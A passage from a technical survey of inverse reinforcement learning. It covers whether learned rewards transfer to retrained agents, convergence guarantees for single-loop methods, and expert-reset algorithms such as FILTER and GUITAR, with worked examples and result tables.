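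Their larger experiments did use gradual updates. In one, they disabled and shrank two of the Ant's legs. A new agent trained on g learned to turn around and crawl, and scored 130. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −59, and an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. So g transferred well enough to produce a new gait, but the agent trained on it scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. On HalfCheetah, it lowered the score of AIRL's own policy from 1,840 to 892.

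The choice of solver can decide whether AIRL's reward transfers. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, with soft actor-critic (SAC), which maximises reward plus entropy and reuses old data. With SAC, AIRL imitated faster and better, but the rewards it learned transferred poorly. When AIRL used PPO to learn the reward and new agents were then trained on that reward with SAC, they came close to agents trained on the true reward in all five transfers, which involved mazes with moved walls and Ants with altered legs. Six rewards saved at different times late in training gave similarly good results, so the success didn't depend on exactly when training stopped.

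Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by an extra term that SAC leaves in the reward:

γα · E[ log π*(a′|s′) ]

α is the weight on entropy, π* is the expert's policy, and the average is over the next state s′ and the expert's action a′ there. The reward depends on the training environment because π* does. The term arises because they assume an expert who maximises reward alone and a learner who maximises reward plus entropy. If both maximised the same objective, the term would vanish. The explanation is therefore a mismatch between the solver and the expert, as with the short-sighted driver and the exact planner, and it would apply even if SAC solved every reward completely.

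Results from Arctic shipping also depend on the solver. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by 202 ships. They trained one, a linear reward, with soft value iteration and another, a neural network, with AIRL and PPO. When they used the rewards to plan complete routes, the linear reward gave the most realistic ones, at 0.77 times the correct length, while the AIRL routes were more than ten times too long. Planning with the AIRL reward using soft value iteration did not solve the problem. When they used the rewards to train new PPO agents, however, the linear reward did worst, and agents trained on the frozen AIRL reward reached their destinations on 59 per cent of trips. Each reward thus did better with the kind of solver used to train it, although the two rewards also differ in form. Reaching the destination is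 also a weaker test than following the route a real ship would take.

### Rewards that new agents could use

The best results on retraining in the original environment come from *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020), which keeps the reward separate from the discriminator. In each round, a solver maximises the current reward plus entropy, and a discriminator then estimates how much more often the expert visits each state than the learner does. The method uses this estimate only to update the reward. Once the visits match, the reward stops changing, whereas GAIL's reward becomes the same for every state and action.

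Ni and colleagues learned rewards from one expert trajectory per robot, then trained new SAC agents to convergence on those rewards. The table shows the agents' scores as fractions of the expert's. The f-IRL scores are averages over three versions of the method.

| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f-IRL, from the loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
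| f-IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy, from the loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Retraining caused almost no loss in performance and improved the results on Ant. On HalfCheetah, an agent retrained on AIRL's reward scored −0.03, but AIRL's own policy had reached only 0.19, so the whole method failed more than the retraining did.

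These robots include the three on which Sapora and colleagues' unrepaired rewards failed, so high-dimensional control alone doesn't rule out a reusable reward. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one reason for Ni and colleagues' better results. They derived their update for a soft-optimal learner, wrote their algorithm with a solver call in every round, separated the reward from the discriminator, and used SAC both in the loop and for retraining.

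*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) removes the learner's lag by learning a single function, Q(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting soft-optimally afterwards. Q determines both the soft-optimal policy, whose action probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s, a), and the reward, which is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state. With continuous actions, the method still needs an approximate policy. On Hopper, the learned reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward.

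That figure doesn't measure how an agent performs when retrained on the learned reward. Suppose the true reward varies evenly between 0 and 1 over 1,000 states, and the learned reward is correct except in one state, where it is 1.5 instead of 0. The correlation is still 0.99, but an agent retrained on the learned reward will stay in that state if it can. Garg and colleagues also say that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so they can't simply be reused in other environments.

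*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests how well such rewards work when the environment changes. In a simulated recommendation service, the researchers gradually removed each user's preferred genre from the available items, so that good policies had to visit states that were rare in the training data. They planned exactly for each learned reward, which rules out a weak solver at that stage. IQ-Learn did well before any items were removed, but its return fell by 17.1 percentage points for every additional 10 per cent of time that the new policy spent outside the states covered in training. The paper's own method, which learns rewards for many tasks together, showed no clear decline. As in Glazer and colleagues' experiments, variety in the training tasks seems to have supplied information that one task could not.

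*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* offers another way to avoid alternating between reward and policy updates. It fits a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, and then extracts a reward from it. It trains each component only once, so no half-trained learner can distort the reward. However, states missing from the demonstrations remain a problem for any method of this kind.

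### Rewards from language-model demonstrations

Recent work has applied these ideas to language models, using good written answers as demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that ordinary fine-tuning on such answers is equivalent, under standard assumptions, to a simplified form of IQ-Learn's objective. A fine-tuned model therefore already contains a reward for each token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. The researchers extracted this reward and used it to train the same model further. This tests whether the reward can improve a model that has already learned from the demonstrations, but doesn't show whether it could train one that hasn't.

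Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a more explicit reward from a small set of features of the whole answer. A simple discriminator uses those features to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward improved results both when they used it to choose among several answers and when they used it in adversarial training, including with a base model that had not first learned to copy the demonstrations. In adversarial training, though, the discriminator keeps adapting to the model, as in GAIL, so success there shows that the loop produces a good model but doesn't show that the reward is reusable. Testing that would require freezing the reward, training another copy of the base model on it, and checking whether the answers still improve once they differ from those the discriminator saw.

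## 2022–2026: how much solving is enough

The loops whose rewards failed on retraining made only small improvements to the policy after each change of the reward. From 2022 onwards, several analyses proved that one policy step per reward step can be enough to learn a good reward, provided the reward changes slowly and the policy steps are accurate throughout the environment. Another line of work required the solver only to do as well as the expert, rather than find the best policy. This can reduce exploration exponentially, but the guarantees cover the policy, not the reward.

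### One policy step per reward step

Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most likely, assuming that the expert follows the soft-optimal policy for it. For a weighted sum of features, this is the maximum-entropy dual again, but the reward can also be a neural network with parameters θ. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

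1. Compute Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, counting both reward and entropy.
2. Replace the policy with one whose action probabilities are proportional to exp Q(s, a).
3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. Move θ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the reward of the expert's trajectory relative to the learner's.

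If the reward stayed fixed, each repetition of the first two steps would multiply the worst error in Q by at most γ. In the loop, the reward also moves, so the policy is chasing a moving target. If one reward update adds at most d to the error, then

new error ≤ γ × old error + d

and the error settles at or below d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. The logarithms of the policy's action probabilities are then within 0.4 of the soft-optimal ones. Halving α halves d, and therefore halves the limit. The gradient bias shrinks too, because policies with similar action probabilities have similar feature counts.

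Smaller steps also make the reward slower to reach a good value. For a run of K rounds, Zeng and colleagues make α proportional to 1/K^σ, with σ between 0 and 1. The policy's lag then contributes an error of order K^(−σ), and the slow movement of the reward contributes one of order K^(σ−1). These orders are equal when σ = ½, which makes both the policy's error and the squared length of the likelihood's gradient of order K^(−1/2), averaged over the run. The proof assumes that the reward's derivatives with respect to θ are bounded and change gradually, and that the distribution over states converges at a geometric rate under every policy. It also assumes that step 1 is exact.

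With a linear reward, this result also applies to retraining a policy on the learned weights. A small gradient means that the exact soft-optimal policy for those weights, which the loop never computes, would nearly match the expert's feature counts. The bound is on the squared mismatch, so the mismatch shrinks only as K^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound is also an average over rounds, so it doesn't guarantee a small mismatch in the last round.

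### What the guarantees cover

With a nonlinear reward, the same theorem guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero. Consider again the driver who takes the long route on 80 per cent of trips, and let the reward for that route be 1 − cos θ. This can take any value from 0 to 2, including the correct one, 1.386. The gradient is

sin θ × (0.8 − σ(1 − cos θ))

where σ is now the logistic function. It is zero at θ = 0, so a loop that starts there never moves. Its reward stays at zero, and its policy takes the long route on only half of all trips.

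Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, obtain a global guarantee for nonlinear rewards represented by a very wide two-layer neural network. Near its random starting point, such a network is almost linear in its parameters, which restores much of the structure of the linear case. Their algorithm takes on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps to come within ε of the reward estimate that makes the demonstrations most likely, so halving ε multiplies the number of steps by 256. Rewards that differ only by shaping give the demonstrations the same likelihood, so a global optimum needn't be the expert's reward.

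Zhang and colleagues also object that exact Q-values are rarely available. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues used SAC updates instead, which their theorem doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues learn Q from samples. One version of their algorithm makes k + 2 learning updates in round k, so total updates grow with the square of the number of rounds. The other makes one update per round and sets the step sizes so that Q adapts faster than the reward.

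For linear rewards, Renard and colleagues also replaced the exact Q-values with estimates. They assume a simulator that can start from any state and action. Each simulated trajectory continues with probability γ after every step, so its undiscounted total equals, on average, the discounted value they need. They return the average of the weights from all rounds and bound how far the expert is from optimal under the resulting reward. The corresponding guarantee for Syed and Schapire's game could be empty because an all-zero reward satisfied it. Entropy prevents this because the best policy under a zero reward chooses at random, and the route driver's policy falls short of it by 0.19.

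Their guarantee includes an error that remains when no permitted reward fits the expert. The absolute values of the weights can add up to at most 1, but the route driver requires a weight of 1.386 when entropy has a weight of 1. The closest permitted weight gives a long-route share of 73 per cent, and more samples don't help. If the designer reduces the weight on entropy to 0.5, the required reward weight falls to 0.69, which is within the limit.

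The guarantees differ in what they promise, and ε measures something different in each row:

| Analysis | Reward | What comes within ε of its target | Order of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | Smooth, nonlinear | Squared gradient of the likelihood (a stationary point) | 1/ε² rounds |
| Zeng and colleagues | Linear | Feature counts of the exact soft-optimal policy | 1/ε⁴ rounds |
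| Zhang and colleagues | Very wide network | Best reward estimate, judged by likelihood | 1/ε⁸ steps |
| Renard and colleagues | Linear | Expert's value under the learned reward, compared with the best value | 1/ε² samples |
| Renard and colleagues | Linear | Action probabilities of the retrained policy | 1/ε⁴ samples |

These computation totals leave out the size of the environment, even though Renard and colleagues re-estimate the value of every action in every state in each round. In a tree of 20 successive choices between two actions, one round requires about 2.1 million estimates. Renard and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible in large problems. "One policy step" in these proofs is thus a full sweep over the environment, far more computation than a few gradient steps on a neural network. The theorems therefore don't contradict the retraining failures that Sapora and colleagues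 found.

### Errors that slower updates do not remove

The argument that the policy catches up relies on the policy reaching the optimum when the reward is fixed. If every policy step instead leaves the values up to b worse than an exact step would, the error settles at or below (d + b)/(1 − γ). Slower reward updates reduce d but not b, and with γ = 0.99, b = 0.01 alone allows an error of 1. The planner that looks five segments ahead has an error of this kind, and training with it ends at 2.773 instead of 1.386, however slowly the weight changes.

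Sevriukov and colleagues use more information about the inner problem. They calculate how the optimal policy's parameters would respond to a change in the reward, and from this how the fit to the expert would change. The resulting derivative, the hypergradient, is the negative product of three factors:

- how a change in the reward alters the gradient of the inner problem
- the inverse of the inner problem's curvature
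- the gradient of the outer loss, which measures the policy's fit to the expert

Calculating the curvature directly takes a lot of computation. If the solver is exact and the policy class contains the soft-optimal policy, the curvature is provably proportional to the policy's Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives of the log-probabilities. When the solver is only close to the optimum, the matrix is used as an approximation.

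In the route example, which is further away, the five-segment planner takes the long route on 67 per cent of trips at the correct weight of 1.386. If the policy's single parameter is the log-odds of the long route, the true curvature is 0.274 and the Fisher value is 0.222, so the approximation makes the update 23 per cent too large. The gradient bias in the third factor is the more serious error, because it drives the weight to 2.773 whichever curvature the designer uses.

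Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as random and compare the whole distribution of returns, to distinguish a steady reward from a risky one with the same average. The resulting inner problem is intractable, so their solver instead maximises a fixed risk measure, by default one that concentrates on the worst 5 per cent of returns. They prove that the algorithm converges in O(1/ε²) iterations, but describe maximising the risk measure as a weaker form of optimality that reaches the original optimum only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, even a perfect solver for the risk measure would be solving a different problem from the one that defines the reward.

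Two experiments tested whether rewards from single-loop training work for new policies. Sevriukov and colleagues trained fresh policies on the rewards that their method and Zeng and colleagues' method had learned. On CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, all the new policies achieved the maximum score of 500. They didn't all behave alike, though, since the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions ranged from 183 to 331. The second task was a standard control problem with continuous actions, in which the expert scored −23.2 and a random policy about −10,800:

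| Method that learned the reward | Score of the new policy | Rank correlation with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues, single loop | −25.4 | 0.91 |
| Hypergradient, full Fisher matrix | −36.8 | 0.95 |
| Hypergradient, compressed Fisher matrix | −28.6 | 0.97 |

The single-loop reward produced the best new policy despite having the lowest rank correlation. These tasks are easy for a solver, so they come close to the conditions the theory assumes.

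In a harder transfer test, Zeng and colleagues learned rewards on the Ant and used them to train new agents in Fu and colleagues' version with disabled legs. Agents trained on their reward scored 188, compared with 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL and 320 for the true reward. When they ran their whole loop on the disabled Ant with the original demonstrations, it scored 222, so a reward that could keep adapting to the learner was still more useful than a frozen one.

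### The cost of searching everywhere

A solver that learns by trial and error has to find the rewarding states before it can improve its policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows how much exploration this can require, using a tree in which the learner makes T choices among |A| actions and each sequence of choices ends at a different leaf. The expert always goes left. Every candidate reward is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere, so the learner gets no feedback to guide its search until it reaches the rewarded leaf.

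They prove that standard IRL loops may need on the order of |A|^T interactions with the environment to come within half of the best value, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the number of choices in an episode. With two actions, the tree of possible choices has about a million leaves after 20 choices and about 10¹⁵ after 50. The bound covers both loops that solve for the newest reward, as maximum-entropy IRL does, and loops that solve for an average of all the rewards so far.

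Imitating this expert is easy because a learner can copy the recorded action at each step without exploring. The search is exponential because the loop passes each reward to a general-purpose solver that doesn't use the demonstrations to guide its exploration. A solver that stored the layout of the tree could also avoid repeating the search in later rounds, but it would still have to do the first search.

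### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner's practice runs in states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP), trains a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. It first places the learner where the expert was just before the last choice and finds the best action there. Then it moves one step earlier, tries each action, and uses the policies it has already trained for the rest of the run. In the tree with 20 binary choices and a reward at the expert's leaf, 40 trials are enough. A second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), trains one policy for all time steps, starting its runs at random points along the demonstrations.

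If the current reward is at some other leaf, this search will usually miss it. This doesn't harm imitation, because the expert gets no reward there either, so the learner is still expert-competitive. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 proof also needed only this comparison with the expert.

As with MWAL, the learner's policies only need to be expert-competitive on average. Suppose that they trail the expert by at most e on average, each under its own round's reward, and that the outer loop chooses rewards with a no-regret method, so that in hindsight no fixed reward would have given a much larger average deficit. The true reward is one such fixed reward. Under the true reward, a mixture of all the policies is therefore worse than the expert by at most e plus the regret, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Swamy and colleagues had concluded in an earlier draft that expert resets would not work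 with rewards chosen this way, because the expert may be far from optimal for them, but this argument holds however far from optimal the expert is.

The number of interactions per round is at most of order

T³|A|²/ε² × log(|Π||F|/δ)

where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, ε is the training error and δ is the probability of failure. This is polynomial in T, but still large. The loss in value can be as high as εT², so keeping the loss constant on longer tasks requires ε to shrink as 1/T². Apart from the logarithm, the bound for a single round then grows as T⁷.

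### Why errors can grow with T²

For a given training error, the loss in value grows at most in proportion to T with ordinary starts, but can grow in proportion to T² with expert resets. Swamy and colleagues show the quadratic growth with an example in which the expert walks safely along a cliff, but a learner that slips at the first step loses one unit of reward at every later step.

If T = 100 and a learner makes a mistake at the first step with probability 0.1 but is otherwise perfect, it loses about 10 in expected value. With expert resets, only one practice run in 100 starts at the first step, so the training error averaged over the expert's states is 0.001. With ordinary starts, every run begins at that step and the training error is 0.1. Expert resets therefore make the training error a hundred times smaller, even though the policy and its loss are the same.

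Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without any practice, can also have errors that grow with T². Expert resets still have an advantage over cloning when the learner can use practice to avoid the consequences of a mistake. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, a corridor has three rows, the expert stays in the middle, and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner's second step goes down with probability 0.1. A cloned first step stays in the middle, so one time in ten the learner spends the rest of the run in the bottom row. With MMDP, the learner tries out the rest of the run and finds that moving up first is safer, because a later slip then leads only to the middle row.

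### FILTER's compromise

Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets (FILTER) starts each practice run in an expert state with probability α, and otherwise where the task normally begins. If ε is the training error on expert states and ε₀ is the error from ordinary starts, the loss in value is at most the smaller of εT² and ε₀T. Swamy and colleagues could not prove a stronger result for the mixture, because a low error on the combined runs doesn't easily give a bound for either kind of start.

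The experiments tested FILTER on three simulated walking and running robots, with 25 expert demonstrations each, and on two large mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, with demonstrations from an existing data set. Cloning alone would have matched the expert on the walking and running tasks, so the learner's action was sometimes replaced with a random one to make them harder. Over ten runs per task, both versions of FILTER found good policies significantly faster than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of the five tasks.

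The best α depended on the task. An equal mix of the two kinds of start worked best for the walking robots, possibly because a robot has to learn to accelerate before it can match the expert's stride. In the mazes, where finding the way is the main difficulty, starting every run from an expert state worked best. The implementation also improved the policy on every state that followed a reset, while the theory uses only the first such state. Swamy and colleagues note that this could weaken the bounds by a factor of T but often helped in practice.

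Resets require a simulator that can place the learner in any chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. Hybrid training, which includes the demonstrations in the data for the policy updates, doesn't itself require resets. The maze experiments combined it with resets, drawing each batch with equal probability from the expert's data or the learner's own runs. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues credit *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) with reducing IRL in general to finding expert-competitive policies.

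### When no available policy matches the expert

Swamy and colleagues assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues drop this assumption, as Christiano did in his example of a human collecting stars. They cite a lower bound that rules out an efficient general solution. For any number C up to 2^T, there are problems with C candidate policies in which every algorithm needs on the order of C queries, to the expert or to a simulator, to find a nearly optimal policy. This holds even if the algorithm knows the true reward.

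Relatively few demonstrations can be enough, so the difficulty is computational. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a tournament that compares every pair of candidate policies and chooses the one whose visits to states and actions best fit the expert's. The number of demonstrations it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies. But a million policies would require about 500 billion comparisons, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

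To make the problem tractable, they assume that the policy class is flexible enough. Starting from the expert's states, they compare the largest improvement that any action could bring with the largest improvement that a policy in the class could bring. The biggest difference, over all current policies and all candidate rewards, is the completeness error ε_Π. Their algorithm, Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Resets (GUITAR), is worse than the expert by at most

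T·ε_Π + T²·ε + T·√(ln|F|/n)

after n rounds with unlimited expert data. More computation reduces the second and third terms. The first is permanent, but it grows only in proportion to T.

ε_Π is a demanding measure because it takes the worst case over rewards. Suppose a game has a single decision, and one candidate reward gives 1 for collecting a star and 0 for anything else. If the learner can't collect stars, ε_Π is 1. Values in this game lie between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information, even if the learner could match the human on every other reward.

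Expert states may also be poor starting points for such a learner. A robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there, or it might move a peg close to a hole but lack the dexterity to insert it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend starting from states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. Because that policy is unknown, they suggest using other data, such as imperfect demonstrations from the same kind of robot. The benefit depends on how well the data cover the states that policy visits. If it visits some state ten times as often as that state appears in the data, the coverage factor in their bound is at least 10, and the data are less useful.

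One test of GUITAR used a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route and the learner had to find another. Of the methods that used practice runs, only GUITAR solved it. When a time limit instead made the second half of the maze unreachable, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, but by a smaller margin than with the barrier. Other tests changed the limb lengths and joint ranges of simulated robots, which made it physically impossible to reset them to expert states. GUITAR learned faster than the standard loop there too. In these tests, the starting states came from an optimal policy for the restricted learner. Someone who already had that policy would not need to train another, so the results confirm that good starting states help but not that they would be available in practice.

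### Why an expert-competitive policy does not certify the reward

Matching the expert's value in this way doesn't guarantee that the learned weights are safe to use with a stronger solver. If V(π) is the value of policy π under a reward r, and V* is the best achievable value, expert-competitive training makes V(π_E) − V(π) small, so the learner π isn't much worse than the expert π_E. A reward that is safe to optimise also needs V* − V(π_E) to be small, so that no policy does much better than the expert. The first difference can be zero while the second is arbitrarily large.

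An inner solver that trains from expert states can match the expert's feature counts even when the expert is not optimal under the current weights. For example, in a tree of 20 binary choices, the expert always goes left. The current weights give a reward of 1 to the leaf it reaches, 5 to the leaf reached by always going right, and 0 to every other leaf. The learner starts from expert states and works backwards from the last choice. If its policies for later choices go left in every state, turning right at any point leads to a leaf worth 0, so it learns to go left throughout. It then matches the expert's value and feature counts exactly, and the outer loop leaves the weights unchanged. A solver that searches the whole tree with the same weights goes right every time.

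Swamy and colleagues suggest that, intuitively, the reward FILTER learns still transfers to other problems, which is a usual advantage of IRL. Their theorems don't establish this, and their experiments score only the policy trained in the loop. The bound from Renard and colleagues does limit V* − V(π_E), with entropy included in the values, but their algorithm must evaluate every action in every state. Expert resets save computation by skipping most states, but a stronger solver may later find a high reward in one of the skipped states.
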